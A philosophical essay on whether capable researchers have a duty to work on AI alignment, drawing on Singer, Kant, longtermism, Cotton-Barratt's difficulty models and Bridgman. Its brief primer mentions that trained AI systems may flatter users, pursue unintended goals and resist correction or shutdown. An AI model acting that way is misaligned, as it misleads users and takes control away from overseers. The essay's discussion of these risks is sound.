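# The moral responsibility of researchers to work on unsolved high-stakes problems

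## The question and the concepts it needs

Some unsolved technical problems could lead to catastrophe if nobody solves them. Do people with the relevant skills have a moral duty to try? The question draws on older debates in ethics about how much people owe to strangers, when difficulty counts as an excuse, and whether a group can have duties that none of its members has alone. It arises for incurable diseases, nuclear waste and asteroid impacts. The leading case today is AI alignment, the problem of making artificial intelligence systems, including those more capable than people, reliably pursue what their developers and users intend.

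Suppose a skilled researcher in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data, has read the arguments that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe and finds them plausible. She has also spent some months on alignment without making progress, and suspects that the problem is beyond her and possibly beyond everyone. A hospital group offers her a job building software that reads medical scans, where she would probably do patients some good within a couple of years. An AI company offers her a job in capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer. May she take the hospital job, and may she take the capabilities job?

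People arguing about cases like hers tend to confuse three questions: whether morality requires her to work on alignment, whether she would deserve blame if she didn't, and whether anyone else has to do the work, whatever she decides. A yes to one does not settle the others. She might have a duty to work on alignment but be blameless for not doing it, for example because a mentor she had good reason to trust told her the field had no use for people like her. Or she might be free to read scans for the rest of her career, while her government or her profession as a whole does wrong by leaving alignment to whoever chooses to work on it.

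### Alignment, briefly

Engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They run a very large network of adjustable numbers on many examples, and an automatic procedure changes the numbers a little at a time so that the outputs score better. The resulting system scores well, but it may not do what they wanted. If people reward a system for answers they like, for instance, training may produce one that flatters them. In a weak system this is mostly a nuisance, since somebody can check the answers, but the problem gets worse as systems improve. Once a system produces code or plans that nobody has the time or skill to check, its developers could miss that it pursues something other than what they meant. A system with enough ability and enough access to other computers might also be hard to correct or switch off. Alignment researchers look for training methods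 that avoid this outcome, and for tests and ways of inspecting a system's inner workings that would reveal it in time. They disagree about whether the problem is solvable.

### Duty, blame and excuse

The word "responsibility" can refer to what a person must do or to what others may hold against her. *Responsibility*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls the first sense prospective and the second retrospective. A parent has a prospective responsibility to look after his child, while a captain is retrospectively responsible for a shipwreck when people blame him for it, even though the sea and the hull also contributed. *Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deals only with retrospective responsibility and sets obligations aside, so it does not address what scientists ought to do.

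"Duty" is the better word for what someone must morally do from now on, and "blameworthiness" for whether others may fairly blame her for what she did or failed to do. The researcher choosing between two job offers this month faces the question of duty. The question of blame comes later, perhaps much later, and the people who ask it will know how things turned out. Despite their name, "forward-looking" accounts of responsibility in the philosophical literature, such as J. J. C. Smart's, are theories of blame, because they justify blaming people by the good effects of doing so.

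Causing an outcome is also different from deserving blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect. She caused it but may not be blameworthy. A researcher who stays out of the field is in nearly the reverse position. She has some reason to expect trouble, but if a catastrophe came, her absence would be one missing contribution among thousands and might have made no difference.

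Someone accused of doing wrong can offer a justification or an excuse. A justification is a reason why the act was not wrong, as when a driver speeds because a passenger is bleeding to death. An excuse is a fact that removes or reduces the blame for an act that was still wrong, as when a driver speeds because his speedometer has just failed through no neglect of his. Excuses make sense only if judging an act is separate from judging the person who did it. *What Is an Excuse?* (Kelly, 2018) starts from the same idea, that an agent may act wrongly and still not be to blame.

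"It was too hard" could be a justification or an excuse, and people who say it rarely specify which. If it is a justification, the researcher never had a duty to work on alignment, and she does nothing wrong by taking the hospital job. If it is an excuse, she had the duty, and her failure to fulfil it was wrong but forgivable. She may still have to make up for it, perhaps by trying again when her circumstances change or by helping in a way she finds easier.

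The line between the two defences is less firm than the standard picture suggests. *Being Fully Excused* argues that three textbook excuses, ignorance, duress and compulsion, bear directly on whether the act was permissible. If this is true of duress, it could easily be true of difficulty, which would then affect the duty itself as well as reduce blame for failing to fulfil it.

Aristotle's list of excusing conditions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, includes intoxication, force of circumstances and coercion. On one reading, these all involve a lack of control, though others may still blame a person for getting into the condition that now excuses her. A researcher who cannot follow the alignment literature because she spent ten years deliberately avoiding it has a weaker excuse than one who lacks the talent.

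### Kinds of duty

Kant distinguished perfect from imperfect duties, and the distinction matters a great deal for career choices. A perfect duty requires or forbids a definite act. The researcher must not fake her data, and honest work in other years doesn't make up for a fraud in this one. An imperfect duty requires her to pursue an end, such as helping others, but leaves open when, how and how much. Kant's own examples, in the *Groundwork* of 1785, were the duties to develop one's talents and to help people in need, and both fit her situation fairly well. Somebody who never helped anyone would violate the second duty, but somebody who helps hospital patients and does nothing about AI apparently would not. So if her duty is imperfect, the hospital job may satisfy it, and anyone who thinks otherwise has to explain why an open-ended duty requires her, specifically, to work on alignment. Much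 of the disagreement in this area is about whether such an explanation exists.

Duties can also be divided into general and special ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Special Obligations*, we owe general, or natural, duties to all persons simply as persons, and special obligations only to some, such as friends, colleagues and those to whom we have made promises. *The Scope of the Objective Agent-Relative* adds that special obligations depend on a person's status or past acts, while natural duties bind everybody regardless of either.

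For the researcher, it is more useful to define a special duty by who has it. In this sense, a special duty is one that some people have and others lack because of their role, abilities, knowledge or past acts. The two definitions usually cover the same duties, but not always. A doctor who comes across a road accident has no relationship with the victim and has promised him nothing, but most people would still expect more of her than of other passers-by because she knows what to do. An alignment researcher would be in the same position on a much larger scale, since the possible victims include almost everyone. Past acts can also create a special duty. A researcher who helped build the systems that now look dangerous might owe repair work that a newcomer does not.

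Finally, some duties may not belong to any individual. A collective duty is one that a group has, or that several people have together, and that no member could fulfill alone. For example, three people may be able to lift a fallen tree off a fourth only by working together. It would be odd to conclude that nobody has to do anything just because none of them could lift it alone.

### Four meanings of "too hard"

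When the researcher calls alignment too hard, she could mean any of four things, and they have different moral consequences.

She may mean that it would take great effort. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's last theorem for about seven years, largely in secret, before he announced a proof in 1993. This took enormous effort but a much smaller personal sacrifice, since he kept his post at Princeton throughout.

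Personal sacrifice is distinct from effort, and it can be large even when the effort is trivial. An engineer whose visa depends on her employer can write a resignation letter in five minutes, but she may lose the right to stay in the country as a result.

A task can also be unlikely to succeed without being arduous. A chemist who tests one more compound against a disease will almost certainly fail, but the test takes only an afternoon and some reagents.

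The fourth meaning is inability. A person who has never studied mathematics cannot check Wiles's proof by this evening, however hard he tries and whatever he gives up. According to the principle that "ought" implies "can", nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do. If the principle holds, inability removes the duty altogether, so there is nothing to excuse. Effort, sacrifice and poor odds do not automatically remove a duty.

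The researcher should be precise about what she is unable to do. She may be unable to solve alignment alone, but nobody has ever solved a problem of that size alone, and the duty people usually have in mind is a duty to work on it, which she can do, however badly. Whether she can do so usefully is an empirical question. Her inability may also be temporary. Two years of study might enable her to do what she cannot do now, and then the main issue is the effort and sacrifice those years would require.

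Poor odds of solving a problem don't by themselves show that her work would make little difference. Her marginal contribution is how much one more person, or one more year of work, changes the chance of success. Suppose one problem has a 5 percent chance of a timely solution without her and 5.1 percent with her, while another has a 95 percent chance either way. Her work changes the odds only for the first. Her contribution also depends on replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the work if she did not, and this applies to every option she has. If the hospital has ten other strong applicants, her taking that job adds less than all the care she would give, because another applicant would have given much of it.

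### The choice of problem in research ethics

The rules of research ethics have mostly concerned how scientists work, including honesty with data, fair credit, and the protection of human and animal subjects. Wider duties to society were a late addition to the curriculum. According to the Office of Research Integrity's *RCR Casebook*, an expert panel recommended in 2008 that courses on the responsible conduct of research cover them, and the US National Institutes of Health added them to its recommended content in 2010. Even writers who take those duties seriously often focus on method. *Ten simple rules for socially responsible science* (Zivony, Kardosh and colleagues, 2023) addresses the harm that studies do through their design, reporting and dissemination, which all come after the choice of what to study.

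Resnik and Elliott (2016), in *The Ethical Challenges of Socially Responsible Science*, treat social responsibility as an essential part of responsible research. They sort the dilemmas it raises into three groups: problem selection, publishing and sharing data, and engaging with society. On their view, the researcher's choice between scans and alignment is therefore an ethical one, not just a matter of taste. But they expect her to weigh social responsibility against her other professional commitments and the need to stay objective, so their view does not require her to choose alignment.

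The researcher also has some freedom to choose which problems she works on. *Shaping science*, a study of research funded under the NIH's HEAL programme, reports that scientists generally decide what to study, within limits set by their disciplines, peer reviewers and funders. Those limits restrict a postdoctoral fellow who needs her next grant much more than someone with several job offers.

Asking what "socially responsible science" requires would probably not get her further. In *Socially Responsible Science*, de Melo-Martín and Intemann review what philosophers of science have meant by the phrase and find that these philosophers disagree about nearly everything needed to apply it. Some place the responsibility on individual scientists, others on funders or research communities. Some think scientists owe it to the taxpayers who fund them, others to everyone the research affects, and others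 above all to marginalised groups. The responsibility might be to avoid foreseeable harm, produce actual benefits, work on neglected problems, or just set priorities by a fair process. It might also be a legal requirement, a moral duty or an ideal. Scientists face legal penalties if they skip informed consent. They might deserve blame, but no penalty, for breaking a moral duty. Ignoring an ideal may justify criticism, but hardly punishment.

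De Melo-Martín and Intemann argue that a general call for responsible science rules out almost nothing when all this is left open, because nearly any project benefits somebody. They grant that broad principles attract agreement and can draw attention to neglected matters. But they think this agreement is easy to get, since people who want incompatible things can all endorse the same principles. They want philosophers to specify what particular agents owe to particular groups in particular activities.

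They doubt that any sound account will make individual scientists the only bearers of responsibility, because individuals control so little of what gets funded or how others use the results. This is persuasive about research agendas but less so about a researcher's choice of where to work, which is one of the few things she does control. They also argue that an account that places the responsibility mainly on individual scientists will struggle to explain how those individuals could owe it to everyone. This objection is harder to answer, because a duty to prevent an AI catastrophe seems to be owed to everyone if any duty is.

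Five positions fill in these blanks differently. The first is that when the stakes are high enough, anybody who can reduce the danger without too great a sacrifice has a duty to help. Its most direct opponents hold that a researcher who does honest, useful work may choose her own problems, so taking on the hardest ones is admirable but not obligatory. A third, narrower view is that particular people have a stronger duty because of what they know, can do, or have already helped to build. Others assign the duty to groups, such as governments, companies and the research community, and hold that each individual only has to do her part in a joint effort. The fifth position is that as long as nobody knows how to make the dangerous thing safe, the duty is to refuse to build it, or to stop. Its supporters reject the assumption that the work must go ahead and somebody must make it safe.

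## The case that high stakes create a duty to help

### Singer's rescue principle

By November 1971, poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people from East Bengal, now Bangladesh, into refugees, and foreign aid fell far short of the cost of keeping them alive. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) argued that people in rich countries were acting wrongly by giving so little. Many later arguments that danger to strangers creates a duty to help start from his.

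In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", Peter Singer assumes that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. His main premise is that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. For example, someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, because muddy clothes matter far less than the child's life. He adds the factual premise that affluent people can prevent deaths from famine by giving away money they would otherwise spend on things they don't need. He concludes that they ought to give it, and that keeping it is wrong, not merely ungenerous.

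Singer also offers a moderate version of the principle, which applies only when we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant. He thinks the strong version is correct and that even the moderate one would change how people in rich countries live.

On either version, the duty doesn't depend on how far away the victims are or how many other people could help. Singer considers someone who reasons that he owes only £5 because the refugees would have enough if everybody in his position gave that much. This would be right if everybody else were giving £5, but they aren't. He may owe less if many others have already given. Similarly, a researcher still has the duty even if thousands of other people could work on alignment, though she may owe less if thousands of them do.

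### From giving money to choosing research

Singer accepts that his argument extends beyond money and that, with the world as it is, people ought to be working full time to relieve great suffering. But a career differs from a donation in ways that make his premises harder to defend.

If the researcher choosing between hospital software and alignment turns the hospital down, some patients may get worse care. Singer would count this as a sacrifice, because his definition includes failing to promote a good of comparable importance. Under his principle, she therefore has a duty to choose alignment only if she can expect to prevent more harm there, so she needs some estimate of what her work would achieve.

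She might also be giving up work she loves. In a later postscript, Singer agreed with the philosopher John Arthur that the moderate principle is too weak, because people can avoid the duty by counting their own pleasures as morally significant. That is hard to justify for fashionable clothes, but a vocation does seem morally significant. So the argument about careers probably needs the strong version of the principle, which fewer people accept.

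The largest difference is in the chance of success. The passer-by at the pond is almost sure to save the child. When defending the refusal of aid to countries that do nothing about population growth, Singer accepts in his postscript that we have no obligation to give aid "unless that aid is likely to be effective". One person's alignment research is not likely to be effective in that sense. To cover it, the principle has to require us to reduce the *chance* of something very bad when the reduction is worth more than what we give up. This is a natural extension, and most people would accept it for a lifeguard with a one-in-ten chance of reaching a swimmer. It is much more controversial when the chance is one in 100,000.

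### When the stakes outweigh personal prerogatives

Many philosophers reject Singer's strong principle because they believe in personal prerogatives, which are permissions to favour one's own interests and projects even when doing something else would be better overall. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, offer an argument that such philosophers could accept. The paper defends the view that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions people face today. Most of it concerns which options are best, but near the end it turns to what people ought to do:

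1. When the stakes are very high, no serious moral prohibition stands in the way, and the personal prerogatives are comparatively minor, one ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
2. The most important decisions facing people today are like this.
3. So in those decisions, one ought to choose an option that is close to the best.

To support the first premise, they point to wartime, when people plausibly lose their ordinary permission to enjoy luxuries, to live with their families, and even to avoid serious risks to their lives. They also note that few people agree with Kant that it is wrong to lie even to save a friend. A theory could accept the premise and still include absolute limits, such as forbidding torture whatever the stakes or always permitting parents to save their own child.

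Career choice is one of their main examples for the second premise. They say that a career that is good for the long-term future might involve some sacrifice, but not nearly enough to justify an absolute permission to refuse. *The moral case for long-term thinking* (MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley, 2021) concludes that we are "morally required" to take up efforts to benefit the long-term future, and it counts guiding the development of AI among them. This seems right for someone with two attractive offers in the same city. It is less obvious for someone who would have to leave her country or her sick parents, and the premise as worded wouldn't apply to her if her prerogative to stay is more than minor.

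In *Staking our future*, Mogensen rejects the principle behind the first premise. One reason to doubt the principle is that it adds up benefits across people. Some philosophers think that no number of small benefits, such as cured headaches, can outweigh a large benefit to one person, such as being saved from death. In a working paper for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, Karri Heikkinen argues that such views conflict with strong longtermism, particularly in cases involving risk. For example, a year of alignment research might lower each living person's risk of death very slightly, while better software might find one patient's tumour in time.

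Greaves and MacAskill reply that this objection would prove too much. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could also expect to make only a tiny difference to any other individual, as could somebody deciding whether to vote or cut her carbon emissions, yet people clearly have a duty to act in some of these cases. The two concede that none of the examples involves passing up a chance to save many identified people. Another weakness is that fighting and voting contribute to joint efforts, so the duty might come from owing a fair share rather than from the sum of tiny benefits. If so, the examples fit a theory of group duties at least as well as they fit Greaves and MacAskill's view.

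### How much difference one more researcher makes

This helps the researcher only if her work has a real chance of mattering. She can't look up how often problems like alignment get solved, because there are so few of them. In 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a simple model for this situation in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*.

In the model, a fixed amount of work solves a problem completely, and anything less achieves nothing. Nobody knows the amount, even to within a factor of ten. A log-uniform distribution is a reasonable way to represent this uncertainty. It gives equal probability to each doubling of the work needed, up to some limit, so the problem is as likely to need between 1,000 and 2,000 years of one researcher's time as between 100,000 and 200,000.

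Call the upper limit *b* researcher-years, and suppose people have already put in *z* researcher-years without success. That rules out every difficulty below *z*, and the remaining probability spreads evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between *z* and *b*. This stretch has length ln(*b*/*z*), where ln is the natural logarithm. One more year covers about 1/*z* of that scale, so the chance that it solves the problem is about

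1 / (*z* × ln(*b*/*z*)).

If, to use invented numbers, *z* is 10,000 and *b* is 10 million, ln(*b*/*z*) is about 6.9, and one more year solves the problem with a probability of about 1.4 in 100,000. If a far more pessimistic researcher sets *b* at 100 billion, the upper limit is 10,000 times higher, but the probability only falls to about 0.6 in 100,000, because it depends on the logarithm of *b*. The work already done, *z*, matters much more, and doubling it to 20,000 cuts the original figure to 0.8 in 100,000.

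So believing that a problem may be extraordinarily hard does surprisingly little to lower the value of working on it, provided it might also be fairly easy. Someone who is sure that alignment needs at least a million researcher-years should think that next year's work has no chance of finishing it, although that work would still count towards the total. The chance of success also depends on the shape of the distribution. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which gives a chance of *α*/*z*, where *α* describes how quickly the probability of greater difficulties falls. With *z* at 10,000, an *α* of 1 gives 10 in 100,000 and an *α* of 0.1 gives 1 in 100,000, and the model does not determine which value of *α* is right.

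Both distributions assume that a solution exists. A follow-up, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), multiplies the result by *p*, the probability that work up to the limit would eventually succeed. For a perpetual motion machine, *p* is close to zero, so the product is too, whichever distribution is used. Failure so far should also lower *p*. Suppose somebody initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that alignment was solvable and that, if it was, solving it would take between one and 10 million researcher-years. After 10,000 researcher-years without success, she should lower that chance to about 30 percent, which reduces the original estimate of 1.4 in 100,000 to about 0.4 in 100,000.

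The value of her work also depends on whether the problem has a deadline. Without one, an extra year of work mostly makes the solution arrive sooner. If 1,000 people are working on the problem when they solve it, her extra year saves about nine hours, which may be worth a lot for a common disease. Alignment has a deadline, because people need the solution before somebody builds a system dangerous enough to require it. Her year matters only if the work needed would not be finished by then without it. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, shows that the chance of this is proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is all the work done before the deadline, including work by people who haven't started yet. If *x* is 100,000 researcher-years, her chance is a tenth of what it was.

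| Assumptions, with 10,000 researcher-years already spent | Chance that one more year makes the difference |
|---|---|
| Upper limit of 10 million | 1.4 in 100,000 |
| Upper limit of 100 billion | 0.6 in 100,000 |
| Limit of 10 million, 30 percent chance of being solvable | 0.4 in 100,000 |
| Limit of 10 million, deadline after 100,000 researcher-years in all | 0.14 in 100,000 |
| Limit of 10 million, 30 percent chance and the same deadline | 0.04 in 100,000 |

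An early deadline raises the value of a researcher's work, since fewer others will have contributed by then. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt collected guesses from a few colleagues and found that extra work aimed at AI arriving within twenty years was about three times as valuable as work aimed at later arrival, even though the colleagues thought early arrival much less likely. When he assumed instead that work done now attracts more work later, work aimed at later arrival was more valuable.

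To compare alignment with the hospital job, the researcher has to convert these chances into lives saved. Using the most pessimistic row, if failing to solve alignment in time carries a 10 percent chance of killing all eight billion people alive, one year of her work saves about 350 lives in expectation, which the hospital job could hardly match. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 percent, the figure is about three and a half, and the hospital job might save more. Both estimates also need adjusting for whether somebody else would have done the work.

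In *Against longtermism*, Vaden Masrani objects that anyone can use such reasoning to take money away from any charitable cause by "fiddling with the numbers". Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with the worry that the numbers are arbitrary. They set out a combination of estimates on which spending on AI safety would do less good than buying bednets against malaria. They call that combination unreasonable, but admit that this is contentious. The model does show that "this might take millions of years of work" is a poor reason for thinking that one more year is worthless, though the figure of 350 is not a measurement.

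### Tiny probabilities of vast benefits

Some people will accept the arithmetic and still refuse to act on it. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die without saving anyone. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it always favours such gambles once the prize is large enough.

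Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), argues that people should treat small enough probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. Otherwise a stranger could talk them out of their savings by promising an astronomical reward that he almost certainly can't deliver. Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), argues that avoiding fanaticism has worse implications than accepting it. Part of his case is that someone who avoids it may have to rank her options differently depending on events in ancient Egypt that she can't affect. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, whose argument Greaves and MacAskill summarise, start from a certain benefit and repeatedly make the prize much larger and its probability very slightly smaller. Anyone who rejects the final gamble must reject one of these steps, and so must hold that at some point no increase in the prize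 can make up for a tiny drop in its probability.

That is a serious drawback, but fanaticism is still hard to accept. The researcher may not have to settle the dispute. On the pessimistic assumptions above, with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, a year of her work has about a one in 23 million chance of preventing one, and forty such years have a chance of almost two in a million. Greaves and MacAskill point out that people sensibly wear helmets and seat belts against one-in-a-million risks of death, the risk of cycling 35 miles or driving 500. A rule for ignoring tiny probabilities would have to ignore those risks too in order to exclude her career.

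They are less confident about smaller contributions. Someone who gives $10,000 to reduce the risk of extinction might lower it by one in ten billion, and people take hardly any everyday precautions for so small a chance of making a difference. A government that spends billions does not face this problem. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, likewise argue that the case for longtermism is more robust for institutions than for individuals.

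### Doubts about the size of the stakes

Longtermists count future generations as well as people alive now, which can multiply the stakes enormously. David Thorstad, in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), argues that this multiplication often fails because of the same pessimism about risk that motivates it. If humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*, in every century, and each century it survives has value *v*, the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20 percent per century, this is 4*v*, and removing the risk for this century alone raises it to 5*v*. At a risk of 1 percent, removing this century's risk raises it from 99*v* to 100*v*. The gain is one century's value in both cases, because the risk returns in the next century.

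Longtermists can answer that the risk may not stay constant. If humanity gets through a dangerous period, perhaps by solving alignment, later centuries might be much safer. This possibility matters even if it is unlikely. If someone gives only a 1 percent chance to the risk dropping from 20 percent this century to 1 in 10,000 per century afterwards, she should value removing this century's risk at about 21 centuries rather than one. Thorstad's defenders can ask why anyone should give even a 1 percent chance to such a convenient hypothesis. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson finds Richard Yetter Chappell's reply to Thorstad persuasive.

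This dispute matters less for the researcher than for longtermism in general, because the estimate of 350 lives counted only people alive today. A critic of that estimate has to argue that catastrophe is very unlikely or that the researcher's work wouldn't help. Some would go further and say that her work could just as easily make things worse. Greaves and MacAskill think that view is too pessimistic about safety work, though the risk of backfiring depends a good deal on the project.

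### Demandingness and personal fit

If morality requires people to keep helping until helping more would hurt them as much as it benefits others, it leaves them very little life of their own. Singer accepts this and regards it as a criticism of ordinary standards rather than of his argument. He also discusses a practical worry he finds in Henry Sidgwick and J. O. Urmson, that people who hear impossible demands will give up on morality altogether. He replies that what people are willing to do depends heavily on what those around them do and expect. He adds that the worry is about what we should demand of others and doesn't settle what we ourselves ought to do.

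One could also accept a cap on how much sacrifice morality can require. Greaves and MacAskill say that most people in rich countries are nowhere near any plausible cap. The demandingness objection seems weaker against choosing one salaried job over another than against giving away most of one's income. But it regains force if the duty extends to people who would first have to retrain. Chappell, in *Puzzling conditional obligations* (2021), observes that if giving to charity is good, there is as much reason to become rich in order to give as to give once rich. Similarly, if skilled people should work on alignment because the work does so much good, others have a reason to acquire the skills. A 20-year-old choosing a degree could act on that reason with fairly little sacrifice, but a surgeon of 50 would have to give up a useful career and several years of income, so a cap might well excuse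 him from retraining.

The researcher may also be bad at the work. The model treats all researcher-years as equal, but one of hers might achieve as much as ten average years or only a tenth of one. If she would achieve little in alignment and a lot in medical imaging, Singer's own principle implies that she should choose medical imaging. This is a good objection to a duty that applies to everyone with a relevant degree, but a weaker objection to a duty to find out whether one is suited to the work, which could take a year or less. She can learn almost nothing about the problem's difficulty from her few months without progress, because it has already gone unsolved through 10,000 researcher-years of work. She can learn a little more about her own aptitude, but not much, because a talented newcomer could easily have made no progress in the same time.

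### A strict duty, an imperfect duty or a strong reason

Greaves and MacAskill conclude that people "ought" to choose near-best options, but "ought" could mean several things. The philosopher Charlotte Unruh argues that the duty of beneficence, or helping others, is inherently limited. In her view, it is an imperfect duty, with no general requirement to choose whatever helps most, even when that would require little sacrifice. The hospital job could therefore satisfy it completely.

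Chappell, in *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, thinks this is far too lax. He imagines someone with a finger on a button that would send a robot lifeguard to a drowning person. It would be indecent to refuse to press it because one's own cause is music. If a second button would support the arts, and only one press would count, some people might think either choice is acceptable, but hardly anyone would think so if the lifesaving button would prevent a genocide.

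These cases are strong evidence against complete freedom to choose whom to help. They don't settle the researcher's choice, though, because pressing a button takes a second and certainly works, while her choice could shape decades of her life and would probably change nothing. Chappell also replies that a good person wants to act well and does more than her duties require, so she would choose the better option whether or not it is a duty. That may be true, but if the researcher had a strong reason and no duty, and chose the worse option, others could say only that she could have done better.

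High stakes give a capable researcher a strong reason to work on alignment. They create a strict duty only if she is reasonably suited to the work, would give up little by doing it, and has good grounds to think it would prevent much more harm than her alternatives. Many capable researchers won't meet all these conditions.

The duty might also apply to her only once she has decided to help. In *Whether and Where to Give*, Pummer imagines two runaway trains, one heading for a single stranger and the other for a hundred. You can stop only one of them, by putting your arm on the track, and you will lose the arm. That is so great a sacrifice that you are permitted to do nothing. But if you do sacrifice your arm, Pummer argues, it would be wrong to save the one rather than the hundred, since you lose the arm either way. So you have no duty to save anyone, but if you are going to save someone,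 you have a duty to save the hundred.

Muñoz and Pummer's *Supererogation and Conditional Obligation* explains acts beyond the call of duty by a conflict between reasons that require an act and reasons that merely justify not doing it. If you would lose an arm by rescuing anyone, that loss justifies not helping, but it can't justify saving one person instead of a hundred, because you would lose the arm either way.

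This has an odd result for careers. Suppose the researcher could also take a harmless, well-paid job making video games. If helping others would require a large enough sacrifice, she is permitted to take it. But if she gives up the money to help people, and the hospital and alignment would require the same sacrifice, choosing the hospital could be wrong. Jeff McMahan, whom Pummer quotes, finds it hard to believe that the only person who has acted wrongly could be the only one who has done any good. Pummer replies that whether an act is wrong can depend on the alternatives. Unlike someone who does nothing, the person who saves one stranger has deliberately refused to save a hundred with no further sacrifice.

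Ordinary opinion only partly supports him. In five preliminary studies, Caviola and Schubert (2020, *Is it obligatory to donate effectively?*) found that participants generally did not think it wrong to give to a less effective charity. The exceptions were when nobody else could help, and when the more effective option was better for some people and worse for no one. Choosing alignment over the hospital would not fall under the second exception, because some patients would lose out.

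The principle also has less force when the better option requires a greater sacrifice. Pummer includes losses to a person's projects and personal concerns, so someone who cares deeply about a less effective cause may support it. In his view, a trivial extra sacrifice makes no difference. If saving the hundred meant losing the arm and also getting a mild sore throat, saving only the one would still be wrong. A researcher who is nearly indifferent between scans and alignment, and believes that alignment would prevent far more harm, is in a similar position. One who went into computing because her father died of a cancer that his doctors missed would give up much more by turning the hospital down.

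## The case that researchers may choose their own problems

Suppose the researcher turns down alignment simply because she finds medical images more interesting. On the free-choice view, she has done nothing wrong. Many scientists probably take this view for granted, and two of its best-known twentieth-century defenders gave different reasons for it. The physicist Percy Bridgman denied that society had any right to ask more of scientists than of other people. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought science would advance fastest if scientists chose their own problems.

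### Bridgman on what society may demand

Bridgman taught at Harvard, where J. Robert Oppenheimer was one of his students, and won the 1946 Nobel Prize for his experiments at very high pressures. In October 1945, two months after the atomic bombings of Japan, he told a Harvard audience that the government and people who had called for the bomb were responsible for it, not the scientist, according to the Harvard Crimson's report, *Prof Bridgman Asks Agreement on Bomb* (1945). Many physicists felt otherwise. Oppenheimer wrote in *Physics in the Contemporary World* (1948) that in some crude sense "the physicists have known sin". Bridgman told *Time* the same year that if anybody should feel guilty, it was God, who "put the facts there".

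Jalloh (2024), in *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science*, sets out Bridgman's argument. Some of Bridgman's contemporaries held that scientists had a moral obligation to make sure society used their discoveries well. Bridgman pointed out that if scientists have this duty, society has a right to demand that they fulfil it, and presumably to punish them if they fail. He thought a free society could have no such right, since "society" is only a collection of individuals, and your ability to do something useful doesn't entitle your neighbours to your labour. He argued that nobody expects an iron miner to make sure that none of his ore ends up in enemy weapons, and that politicians already have the laws and budgets to control atomic energy if it needs controlling.

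Bridgman was writing about the uses of discoveries, but his argument applies at least as well to the choice of problem. A researcher who is asked to think about the consequences of her work might spend an afternoon on it, but one who is asked to work on alignment would spend years.

Bridgman's argument is weak where it moves from "society may not demand it" to "there is no duty". Often nobody has a right to demand that a person fulfil an imperfect duty. No particular beggar has a claim on a rich man's money, and no court should punish the rich man for keeping it, but he still acts badly if he never gives anything to anyone. Bridgman therefore has a good argument against conscripting researchers but a much weaker one against their having a duty.

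Bridgman also made a large exception for wartime. In his last book, published in 1959, he wrote that the only decent course in a war is for everyone to contribute what they can against the common danger, and he accepted that this meant compulsory service for all. He had acted on something like this view himself. In October 1942 Oppenheimer reported that Bridgman was dissatisfied with his war work and wanted a more intensive job. Bridgman went on to measure how uranium and plutonium behave under pressure, which helped the designers of implosion bombs like the one that destroyed Nagasaki. Greaves and MacAskill appeal to the same intuition about wartime when they argue that high stakes override personal prerogatives. Bridgman's followers can still deny that the risk from AI resembles a war, since people dispute whether the risk is real and nobody disputed in 1942 that there was a war.

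Bridgman also let his moral views affect how he ran his laboratory. In 1939 he announced that he would no longer discuss his experiments with citizens of totalitarian states. *Bridgman Errs as Scientist, Democrat*, published in The Harvard Crimson, objected that scientific truth could never belong to one nation. Bridgman was free to make this decision, though others were entitled to object.

Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, argues that a scientist's role does not exempt her from ordinary moral responsibilities. Some roles do reduce them. A defence lawyer need not report a client's past crimes, but only because the legal system gives other people the job of uncovering them. Nobody has the equivalent job in science. If somebody did, they would have to oversee decisions deep inside the research, and scientists would lose most of the autonomy that the exemption was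 meant to protect. Douglas also denies that knowledge is valuable enough to justify any harm, since we wouldn't let scientists test chemicals on children to get it. Scientists are therefore responsible, like everybody else, for recklessness (knowingly creating an unreasonable risk) and negligence (creating one that they should have noticed).

Douglas's argument is a convincing reply to Bridgman, but it concerns people who create risks. A farmer who burns off his field on a dry day and lets the fire spread is reckless or negligent, while a neighbour who never joined the fire brigade is neither. The argument therefore applies to the capabilities job but has little bearing on the hospital job. A defender of free choice could accept it and still say that researchers may pick any problem that doesn't endanger others.

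### Polanyi against planned science

Polanyi was answering people who wanted to direct science. In *The Social Function of Science* (1939), the crystallographer J. D. Bernal argued that scientists wasted much of their effort, that profit and war shaped too much of the rest, and that planned and better-funded research could do far more about hunger and disease. Bernal was a Marxist who admired Soviet planning. *The Origins of Michael Polanyi's Idea of Science* traces Polanyi's view to his criticism of this kind of policy.

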